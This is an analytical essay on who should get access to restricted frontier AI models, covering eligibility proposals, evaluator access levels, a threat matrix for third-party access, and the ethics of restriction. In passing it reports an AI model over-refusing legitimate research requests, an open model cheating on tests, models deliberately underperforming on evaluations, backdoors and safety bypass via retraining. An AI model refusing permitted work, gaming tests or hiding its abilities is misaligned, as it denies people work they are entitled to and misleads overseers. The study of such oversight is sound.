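The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier AI developers, so its members decide who gets access to their models. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says firms should weigh a model's benefits for defenders along with its dangers. In the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, a representative told policymakers that AI agents able to find unknown flaws benefit society when "responsible cyberdefenders" control them. The hospital would want to know what makes a defender responsible, but the Forum does not appear to have published a paper on trusted access.

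BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies that depend on the models, called for a structured and predictable process that gives trusted defenders access before a model's release so they can repair critical flaws first.

Four employees of Comcast, a US internet and cable company, proposed a public system called Responsible Advanced Access in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They argue that AI companies should not decide alone who gets early access. The system would have to settle who is eligible, what participants must do, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules. They favour organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and would also admit those whose technology is especially well placed to produce useful findings.

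Comcast would probably qualify under this rule. It already took part in Project Glasswing, according to RSA Conference's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026). Large infrastructure companies wrote the rule and would be among the first to benefit, though that doesn't make it wrong. The paper also doesn't specify how serious a disruption has to be. Almost any hospital could claim that its closure would endanger the public, so a developer would still have to decide which hospitals to admit first.

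Eligibility may also matter less if early access is too short. In Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*, Amy Robertson of MITRE, a US research organisation, said that 30 days might be enough to find some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders to deal with them. The US executive order does not guarantee trusted partners even 30 days.

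### What makes an applicant eligible?

The table compares the five most developed proposals. "Not stated" means that the proposal gives no such criterion for users.

| Proposal | Identity | Institution | Purpose | Record | Social benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS | Stricter checks for stronger models | Security and readiness to use AI | Must serve the developer's defensive goal | No malicious behaviour; incidents resolved | Central: how many people depend on the applicant |
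| Kembery and Reed | Not stated | Type of user group | Likely uses by each group | Not stated | Weighed for each group |
| Toh and Jain | Required as capability rises | Vetted organisations in the top tier | Approved purposes in the top tier | Not stated | Not stated |
| Carter and Butchello | Required above the lowest risks | Link to a suitable institution or group | A reason, then a specific project | Publications, as one sign of being a scientist | Not stated |
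| Aspen Digital | Not stated | Consequences if it stopped working | Rules on permitted use | Not stated | Central: protection of the public |

Only IAPS proposes checking directly whether an applicant has behaved badly before. Carter and Butchello look at a scientist's publications, which show that she does research but not that she handles dangerous material responsibly. An applicant's record is useful evidence, but relying on it would disadvantage new organisations that have had no chance to build one.

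How the proposals treat social benefit matters more for the hospital. Carter and Butchello would give access to anyone who meets their standard, whether the work could help ten patients or ten million. IAPS and the Comcast paper give priority to applicants whose protection would help the most people, so an honest and competent applicant can lose to a more important one.

The proposals can produce very different results for the independent researcher. IAPS would let her develop exploits under monitoring because she finds flaws in software that others rely on. She would probably not get access under the Aspen Digital proposal, because nothing important would stop working without it. Toh and Jain reserve the top tier for vetted organisations in one passage but mention vetted researchers in another, so it is unclear whether she would qualify.

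The proposals would also treat the gene-therapy company differently. Carter and Butchello would let its scientist use the hosted tool after a basic check of her email address and affiliation. Toh and Jain list biological design among the fields with the gravest possible consequences. If a regulator gave the tool a 3 for that reason alone, the company would have to be vetted as an organisation and get its purpose approved.

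The two proposals differ on whether the hospital should have direct access to the model. Under the Comcast paper's criterion, the hospital would be eligible if it could handle the model securely, because patients could die if its systems failed. IAPS agrees that the hospital is critical, but if the hospital has no security team, IAPS would rather give the model to a company that can test the repair for it.

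## What access should outside evaluators and researchers get?

The hospital wants to use Mythos to test its own systems, while an outside evaluator wants to use it to test Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Turning down the hospital denies it a tool, but turning down the evaluator denies everyone else a check on Anthropic and may spare the company some unwelcome findings. Evaluators therefore have a claim to access that other applicants lack, and developers have a reason to resist it.

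Third-party evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and try to break their safeguards. Some are public bodies, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and others are nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) observed that outsiders often had only API access, and even that was at the developer's discretion. Developers have some reason to cooperate, since outsiders may catch problems their own staff missed. But a developer could also give an evaluator a few days with a heavily filtered model and then advertise the model as independently tested.

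### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common vocabulary for these arrangements in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate three things a developer can grant (use of the model, information about it, and time) and combine them into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

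| Level | What the evaluator gets | Time | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | The model's answers and reasoning, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off, basic facts about training and safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each answer, the filters' responses, the methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in capability |
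| AL3 | The model's internal computations, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A release that depends on the evaluation |

At AL1, an evaluator can judge the model only by its output. If a model produces a particular working exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. At AL2, she can also see the probability the model assigned to each token, which lets her estimate the chance of that exploit even if it never appears. Retraining can bring out abilities that the model's safety training had suppressed.

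AL3 lets an evaluator inspect activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. These may reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Most of the evidence that inspecting activations works comes from open-weight models, and in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. They also warn that one kind of access cannot always replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find from the model's answers, even for an evaluator who also has all the training data.

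### "Appropriate access" in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. The Code sets out three standards for what is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but accept that others could read the Code differently.

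Parts of the Code are more specific. It calls for evaluators to get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and it treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. But in 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two of the best-known evaluators, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by that measure falls short of even AL1 access.

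Best practice is also an awkward standard here because it means what model providers accept as good practice. If they all gave outsiders very little access, each could still claim to follow best practice, which makes the standard easier to evade than the fixed number of days.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Deeper access carries risks. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the dangers that each kind of access creates. The report, written for RUSI, draws on 39 experts, including developers' staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

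The report describes seven threats:

- Model theft: somebody gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the answers.
- Capability reconstruction: somebody learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: somebody alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Safety bypass: somebody tricks the model past its safeguards.
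- Accidental exposure: a mistake makes sensitive information public.
- Credential compromise: somebody steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the evaluation, and somebody exploits it.

The matrix adds weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. It rates a threat high if the access is a main means of carrying it out, medium if the access makes it meaningfully easier, and low if the access contributes only indirectly.

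| Kind of access | Example | Threats rated high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Prompts and answers | Safety bypass |
| Reading internals | Weights, activations | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Writing to internals | Retraining, changing safety controls | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence |
| Configuration | The developer's standing instructions to the model | None |
| Training data | Samples of the data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
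| Evaluation data | Results of earlier tests | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | Running code, reaching a network | Persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers | Credential compromise, persistence |

Write access ranks as the riskiest kind of access because it lets someone tamper with the model itself. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so its effect ends with the session. Someone with write access could remove the safety training or plant a backdoor, and everyone who used the model afterwards would get the altered version.

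The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack would do. If the matrix ranked threats by damage, reading the weights might come first, because a developer can restore a corrupted model from a clean copy but cannot recall stolen weights. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from ordinary security failures, not from evaluations.

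The matrix has no column for the dangers of refusing access, such as a harmful ability that nobody finds before release. Hurel and colleagues say elsewhere in the report that tight restrictions keep evaluators from finding risks, but a developer that consulted the matrix alone would see only reasons to refuse a request.

### One request under both schemes

Suppose a developer is about to release a model behind a classifier that blocks requests for exploits. A nonprofit wants to know how well the model writes exploits without the classifier, and whether attackers could get around it. It asks for four things:

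- a version of the model that does not refuse
- permission to retrain the model on examples of exploits
- the classifier's responses to test prompts
- an account of how the company ran its own tests

Under the taxonomy, the version without refusals belongs to AL1 and the other three items to AL2. If the model is much more capable than its predecessor, AL2 would be suitable, and the nonprofit would have at least 20 working days. The nonprofit would have to ask for AL3 if it wanted to inspect all the model's activations to check whether the model was hiding its abilities.

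RUSI's scheme rates the risks in the request separately. Prompting the model carries a high risk of safety bypass, and the developer's test methods carry a high risk of accidental exposure. Retraining counts as write access, which has four high risk ratings. The developer would choose protections for each risk. It could confine the retraining to an isolated environment, require hardware security keys and make the nonprofit's logins expire automatically. The two sides would also agree on how to vet the nonprofit's staff, which sessions to log, and how quickly the nonprofit must report a dangerous capability.

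The schemes seem to disagree about retraining. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks, while RUSI places retraining in its riskiest category. Both can be right if the nonprofit retrains a separate copy under the protections RUSI recommends, because it then can't corrupt the model the public will use. The copy is still dangerous because retraining may have removed any safeguards it had left, so the developer has to keep it from leaking.

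Both schemes aim to allow thorough scrutiny while maintaining security. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators examine a model in depth, through a special interface or at the developer's offices, while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts would further reduce the risk. RUSI would give evaluators only the access a particular test requires and match the protections to the threats.

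Under either scheme, the nonprofit works inside a system that the developer runs and can monitor. Monitoring helps protect the model, but it also shows the developer how the nonprofit tests, and the developer could use that to prepare its next model for the same tests. If the developer refuses the request, the nonprofit has no one to appeal to and, unlike the EU's AI Office, no legal power to examine the model.

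### Who chooses the evaluators?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees much more access than outside evaluators usually get. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR's access is therefore wider than AL3 in some respects, since its staff can see how the company works, and narrower in others.

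The right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

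UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on an important point, because Anthropic chose METR itself. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

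Evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no money from it, according to the conditions reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator, seems to fail that test. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

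Dependence on a developer's goodwill can also make evaluators careful about what they say. In July 2026 researchers debated online whether METR should disclose any special access it had to Fable. One argued against disclosure because it would lead other groups to pester the companies for the same access. Another replied that safety organisations had no reason to make the companies' arguments for them.

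### Researchers without a contract

Many academics and independent researchers have no agreement with a developer. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable models. Others could not explain their results because they did not know how the developer had built or trained the model.

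The access researchers needed varied by field. Those who measured what models could do mostly managed by sending ordinary prompts and reading the answers, though they expected this to become inadequate. Those who studied how models arrive at their answers often had to inspect and change the models' internals.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research API for trusted researchers, with these features:

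- clear information about the model, its size and its training data
- the scores behind each answer, and control over how the model picks its words
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- retraining
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They did not say how a developer should decide whom to trust, so a researcher at a little-known institution could still have trouble getting access.

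The expectation about ordinary requests has held up, since Charnock and colleagues now think such requests support only basic assurance. Some evaluators can now see material they couldn't in 2023, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions so that METR could evaluate the model before release.

Independent researchers have gained less. In the comments on Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), one participant recalled that outsiders could once get an early version of GPT-4 by messaging someone. Another thought that access to any unreleased model might now need government approval. A third knew of programmes that relaxed cybersecurity safeguards but of none that relaxed Fable's restrictions on AI research. A scientist who studies how models learn could run into those restrictions and have no way to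 apply for an exemption.

*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warns that researchers could also be sued for infringing copyright or breaking a company's terms of service. Some people who advised the agency proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for research into AI risks. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) also examines safe harbours, along with the cost of access and ways for researchers to appeal when a company enforces its rules against them. RUSI's list of protections includes a safe harbour for good-faith research, but only as a term in a contract, and independent researchers have no such contract.

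### Access for research on other problems

Outsiders may also need strong models for their own work, whether or not they study the models. Nardo worries about a growing gap between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outside groups such as safety researchers and auditors. Nardo estimates that these groups could spend billions of dollars on AI labour, but the money would buy much less if they couldn't use the best models.

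The argument depends on how fast AI improves. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. In a forecast Nardo cites, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older might double its speed. By February 2029 the speedups are 84-fold and 9-fold, so the same three-month delay puts outsiders much further behind. The forecast is speculative, and Nardo thinks it overstates the gap, because outsiders do more of the kind of work that AI speeds up less.

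Nardo lists five possible causes of the gap, starting with the most serious: developers may withhold their best models, release them late, add safeguards, charge too much or limit use, or prevent outsiders from retraining them. In July, Nardo estimated perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. Developers have kept releasing models since then, so withholding models has not yet become the main problem.

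Safeguards may matter more than Nardo thought. Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals, but several did in reply. One said cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, said Fable had often blocked requests to review documents and think through ideas.

Someone who wants a model to speed up her research has a weaker claim to access than an evaluator. Much like the hospital, she has to show that the benefit justifies the risk. Nardo's list of outsiders who deserve access includes METR, grantmakers and people working on brain uploads, who are all "trying to make the future go well". A reviewer could not use that as a criterion, since most applicants would say the same of themselves. Project Glasswing's criterion would exclude nearly everyone on the list, because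 an attack on their code would not endanger millions of people.

One reply to Nardo suggests that admitting more outsiders may become easier. As models grow more dangerous, developers will have to guard against their own employees, or against spies who steal an employee's login. The systems they build for this could also make it safer to give outsiders deep access, including the ability to retrain a model. If there were only one outsider for every five employees with access, the overall risk might not rise much.

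## When is it right to restrict access?

A company that turns the hospital away owes it a reason, and so does a government that tells the company to do so. The usual defence of a restricted model has four premises:

1. The capability can cause grave harm.
2. Restricting access prevents a meaningful share of that harm.
3. Less restrictive safeguards would not be enough.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the benefit lost.

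A critic can dispute any of these premises, or accept them all and argue that the restriction still violates someone's rights or gives someone too much power. The premises also have to hold for the specific ability and users being restricted. For example, the risk that a stranger could design a virus with Mythos does not justify refusing the hospital an exploit for its own appointment system.

### The dual-use dilemma

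Philosophers studied this problem in biology long before AI developers faced it. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes a conflict between promoting good and giving other people the means to do harm. In one of its examples, scientists in Australia were trying to control plagues of mice by altering a mild mousepox virus to make the mice infertile, and they accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. Terrorists might use the same finding to make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

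Almost any knowledge has some harmful use. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, therefore limits the dual-use problem to cases where the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether the work is permissible. In a letter about Miller and Selgelid's paper, Resnik asked whether the harm would have to be ten deaths or a hundred, a million dollars or a hundred million. AI developers face the same question whenever they call a capability dangerous.

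Douglas also examines what he calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may make decisions about their work without judging the morality of its likely uses. A developer who took this view would sell Mythos to anyone and leave the police to deal with misuse. Companies that restrict their models have rejected this view, at least for some capabilities.

Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research because they regard knowledge and free inquiry as good in themselves. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but they think it can be met. If a researcher found an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, Miller and Selgelid would share the method only with scientists who could develop a vaccine or treatment, and keep it from the public until one was widely available. Project Glasswing has much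 the same design, but gives access to software companies instead of vaccine scientists.

They also recommend looking for a third option before accepting a painful trade-off. For example, a journal might publish a finding without the details needed to repeat the experiment. Structured access gives AI developers more such options than journal editors have, which makes a total refusal harder to justify.

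### Can the capability cause grave harm?

Miller and Selgelid assess the danger of research with three questions, each for different experts. Scientists can judge whether the work could produce something dangerous, security experts whether somebody would use it in an attack, and public health experts how many people would suffer. Multiplying the probability of the bad outcome by its severity gives a crude measure of the danger. For the hospital's exploit, the equivalent questions are how well Mythos writes exploits, how many criminals would use it to write them, and what happens to patients when an attack succeeds.

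AI evaluations mostly measure the model's skill. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended bank.

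It is harder to measure how many people would use the skill for harm. The state-sponsored operation of late 2025, which automated most of its work with a commercial model, shows that some attackers will use the models they can get. The premise is therefore reasonably well supported for cyber capabilities. The evidence is weaker in biology, because the gene-therapy test covered only an early step towards a dangerous virus. But the possible harm is much larger because a disease spreads from person to person, so even a small probability of harm could satisfy the premise.

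Such estimates can be badly wrong in both directions. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted that a project on mouse contraception would create a risk of vaccine-resistant smallpox. Selgelid later complained that science and security experts had dominated the debate about dual-use research, although the dilemma is ethical. Those experts can estimate a danger, but their expertise does not cover how much of it people should accept.

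### Does restriction keep the capability from attackers?

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source. They had used it regularly since then, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

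One breach does not make a restriction useless. But vetting only screens people who apply for access, and the people best able to get in without permission may also be able to do the most with the model.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the second premise. If attackers can soon download something as good as Mythos, Anthropic's restriction only delays them. AISI and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, both estimated the delay for cyber capability in 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate covers general capability.

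| Estimate | Published | What it covers | How far open models lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of about four months. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November, but AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems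 to have narrowed. Epoch's higher figure in October does not show that the gap widened again, because Epoch used a different measure and a newer open model.

AISI warns that its result does not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since tested GLM-5.3, which came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the finding. A model that matches another on one benchmark may trail it elsewhere. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

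Even if the true lag is closer to a year, restricting a closed model can't keep the capability from determined attackers for long. It can still prevent harm in the meantime, but how much depends mainly on what defenders do with those months.

### The case for a head start

In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes the usual plan for releasing a dangerous model. The developer first gives it to defenders, then to customers trusted not to abuse it, and finally to everyone, perhaps once better models exist. By the time everyone has access, attackers cannot use the flaws that defenders fixed in the first stage. Because the restriction is temporary, most legitimate users lose only some months of access.

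The plan works only if software companies with early access find flaws and write fixes, and their customers install them, before attackers have a comparable model. Installation is the least reliable step. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so releasing many fixes at once can increase the danger for anyone who updates late.

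After Hugging Face used an open-weight model to fight off an attack on its systems, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems able to stop one attack could fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who calls this overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. If he is right, a head start of four to seven months helps a hospital only if its suppliers do most of the work.

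The head start also gives a developer no reason to refuse the hospital, which is itself a defender. It justifies keeping the model from people who are not defenders, or whose claims the developer cannot check. The June directive instead led Anthropic to cut off both attackers and defenders. According to *Should Everyone Get Magic Powers?*, a commentary from the same week, more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they warned could make everyone less secure.

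### Would something less restrictive be enough?

Anthropic could sell Fable to the public by blocking only certain kinds of request, which is evidence against restricting a whole model. The third premise therefore supports restricting exploit development much better than it supports restricting everything Mythos can do. Even within exploit development, a product that returns only finished repairs is less restrictive than a refusal.

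In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues for regulating how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. He argues that most law works this way, holding the person who does harm with a general-purpose tool responsible rather than the toolmaker. He would also secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to critical systems. But punishment is a weak deterrent to people the police cannot reach, such as a ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite its members, and it cannot reverse a harm such as a pandemic.

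Other measures would make an attack harder. Miller and Selgelid suggest licensing laboratories that use dual-use technology and checking who buys DNA synthesisers, the machines that assemble genetic material. Leicht wants governments to strengthen society's defences, partly so that developers have less reason to withhold models. Unlike restricting a model, these measures also work against people using open-weight models and do not deny the hospital a tool. But they take time. A hospital cannot replace its old equipment within the few months that restriction provides, so a temporary restriction may be necessary even where better defences will eventually make it pointless.

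The third premise also depends on the kind of access. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so it calls for more caution than letting the hospital use Mythos through an API. Even if the developer later ends API access, it cannot take back any exploits the hospital has already obtained.

### Does the harm prevented outweigh the benefit lost?

Vetting can turn away far more legitimate applicants than malicious ones. Suppose that 100,000 people and organisations apply for a restricted model, that 100 of them are malicious, and that vetting refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest. It would stop 90 malicious applicants but also refuse 4,995 legitimate ones, so more than 98% of those refused would be legitimate.

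Let H be the average harm prevented by refusing a malicious user, and B the average benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Compared with admitting everyone, the restriction pays only if

90 × H > 4,995 × B, which means H > 55.5 × B.

If each legitimate applicant who is refused loses a benefit worth $10,000, refusing a malicious one has to prevent more than $555,000 of harm on average. That seems plausible for exploit development, since one successful attack on a hospital could cost far more, but not for a model that only explains how old malware worked.

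Suppose attackers would cause half of the harm anyway by turning to other models. Refusing a malicious user then prevents only half of the harm he would have done with the restricted model. That harm has to exceed 111 times B, or $1.11 million in the example.

The hospital can turn to other models too. If legitimate users can also recover half of their lost benefit that way, the ratio falls back to 55.5. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for restriction only if they replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. This could happen if a criminal group has the skill and hardware to run an open model and the hospital does not.

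The result is sensitive to other assumptions as well.

| Assumption | Malicious users stopped | Legitimate users refused | Harm must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 90 | 4,995 | 55.5 × B |
| Half the harm would occur anyway | 90 | 4,995 | 111 × B |
| Vetting refuses 1% of legitimate applicants | 90 | 999 | 11.1 × B |
| Only 10 applicants are malicious | 9 | About 5,000 | About 556 × B |

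In the third case, more accurate vetting makes the restriction five times easier to justify. The fourth shows the problem with vetting large groups in which almost nobody is dangerous. A developer can't know which case it is in without some idea of how many applicants are malicious, and it can learn little from the ones it catches about the ones it misses.

An average also leaves out which users get through. A state intelligence agency can invent a more convincing company than an amateur can, so the ten malicious users who pass may be the most capable of the hundred. If those ten would have caused most of the harm, stopping the other 90 prevents much less harm than it appears to. In biology, a single user might account for nearly all of the possible harm, and H is then little more than a guess about one very unlikely event.

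The sum omits several harms. The 94,905 legitimate applicants who get in still have to collect certificates and wait for an answer. Some people never apply because they expect a refusal or do not want to give their names. B should also include losses to people who depend on the applicant, such as the hospital's patients. A reviewer who considers only the applicant's own interests will underestimate B.

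The total would be the same if all 4,995 refused applicants were small clinics in poor countries, but that would be unfair in a way that random errors are not. Miller and Selgelid raise the deeper objection that adding up benefits and harms may give too little weight to people's rights, which perhaps override some future gains.

### Free inquiry and free expression

Miller and Selgelid argue that free inquiry is a fundamental human right that can sometimes override collective goals, including national economic interests. They accept that it can give way to other rights, notably the right to life, but hold that a general worry about terrorism does not justify censoring a particular piece of research. The censor has to show a high risk that somebody will misuse that research.

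Refusing a biologist access to Mythos interferes with her inquiry less than forbidding her to publish would, because she can still run experiments and report what she finds. But the difference shrinks as models become ordinary research tools. Miller and Selgelid understand inquiry as seeking the truth by reasoning with others, which includes testing one another's claims. If one laboratory uses Mythos to reach a result, laboratories without access may be unable to check it.

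Some also object that restrictions slow science down. Miller and Selgelid reply that science has progressed without ever being completely open, even in nuclear physics, which has a long history of censorship. They concede that nuclear physics also built on published work such as Einstein's, and that science might have advanced further with fewer restrictions. They would accept a small loss to either science or security for an enormous gain to the other. This doesn't settle the many cases in which restricting access would substantially harm science and allowing it would substantially harm security.

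The strength of the free expression objection depends on what the user asks for. A lecturer who wants an explanation of a famous attack is asking for information, and a filter that blocks the whole subject keeps her from getting it. The hospital engineer wants working code that can break into a system. That code is closer to a tool than to information, so freedom of expression gives her a weaker claim to it.

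Who imposes the restriction matters too. People hold these rights mainly against governments, and the right to science likewise places duties on states. A company is normally free to choose its customers. That freedom is a convincing defense of a refusal when the rejected customer can buy a similar product elsewhere. It is less convincing when only two or three companies sell anything comparable, or when the company refused the customer at a government's request.

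### The danger of concentrated power

Howard argues that restricting access is itself dangerous. Anyone with full access to a powerful model can do far more than someone limited to a filtered service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. Everyone else who wants power would try to steal the models or take over the organisations that control them. The intrusion into Mythos Preview fits his prediction that restricted models will leak. But in June a single government order made Anthropic switch off its best models, which is evidence against the idea that developers already rival states.

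Leicht is more worried about that government. A restriction that begins with real security concerns can become a bargaining tool, and he expects a US administration eventually to use access to frontier models in trade or other disputes. An intelligence agency might also delay a model's release to exploit the flaws the model finds before anyone repairs them. Start-ups and foreign companies would suffer because they have the least influence over who gets on the list.

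In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. When Anthropic reversed its hidden restriction on AI research with Fable, Konwinski wrote that the real problem was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that the decision was bad. He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, pointing out that medicine and aviation improved when many people could find and correct mistakes.

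Konwinski proposes a research commons that would use public and philanthropic money to give scientists outside the big companies the computing power and models to work at the frontier. He concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. If the commons built a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos can, its managers would have to decide who could use it, just as the companies do, and Konwinski does not explain how they should decide.

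Judging restrictions one at a time tends to miss the danger that together they concentrate power. Refusing access to one hospital barely adds to Anthropic's power, so the benefits of each refusal might outweigh its harms. But thousands of refusals over several years could give one company great influence over which security firms and laboratories succeed. A defender of restriction therefore has to justify the whole system as well as each decision.

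Critics object that restricting access prevents little harm and that it concentrates power, but these objections usually can't both be strong at once. If open models are only a few months behind, restricting closed ones prevents little harm, but it also gives the gatekeepers only a few months' advantage. A much longer lag would increase both the harm prevented and the concentration of power. The main exception is a future in which AI speeds up research so much that even a three-month lead is decisive.

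The concern about power is also partly separate from whether to restrict access at all. *Should Everyone Get Magic Powers?* notes that "the power to bestow power is also power" and calls for checks on whoever holds it, such as independent audits of the companies. The neutral third party that Shevlane suggested could refuse the same dangerous applicants as Anthropic does, without owning the model or competing with the people it turns away.

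## How should limited access be shared, and who should decide?

Suppose a developer trusts four applicants to use a restricted model honestly but can take on only one this month. The applicants are a large bank with its own security team, the small hospital that wants to test the repair to its appointment system, a volunteer who maintains a free software library that thousands of programs use, and a public agency that pays out benefits in a poorer country. Since the developer trusts all four, it needs some other way to rank them, and the three it turns down may ask what gives it the right to choose.

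### Principles from medicine

Medicine has faced this problem for decades. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle decided which patients would get scarce dialysis machines, partly by judging their worth to society, and critics objected that the committees favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examine eight principles for such choices. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something morally relevant, and flawed if it lets something irrelevant affect the result. A fair system can include insufficient principles but not flawed ones.

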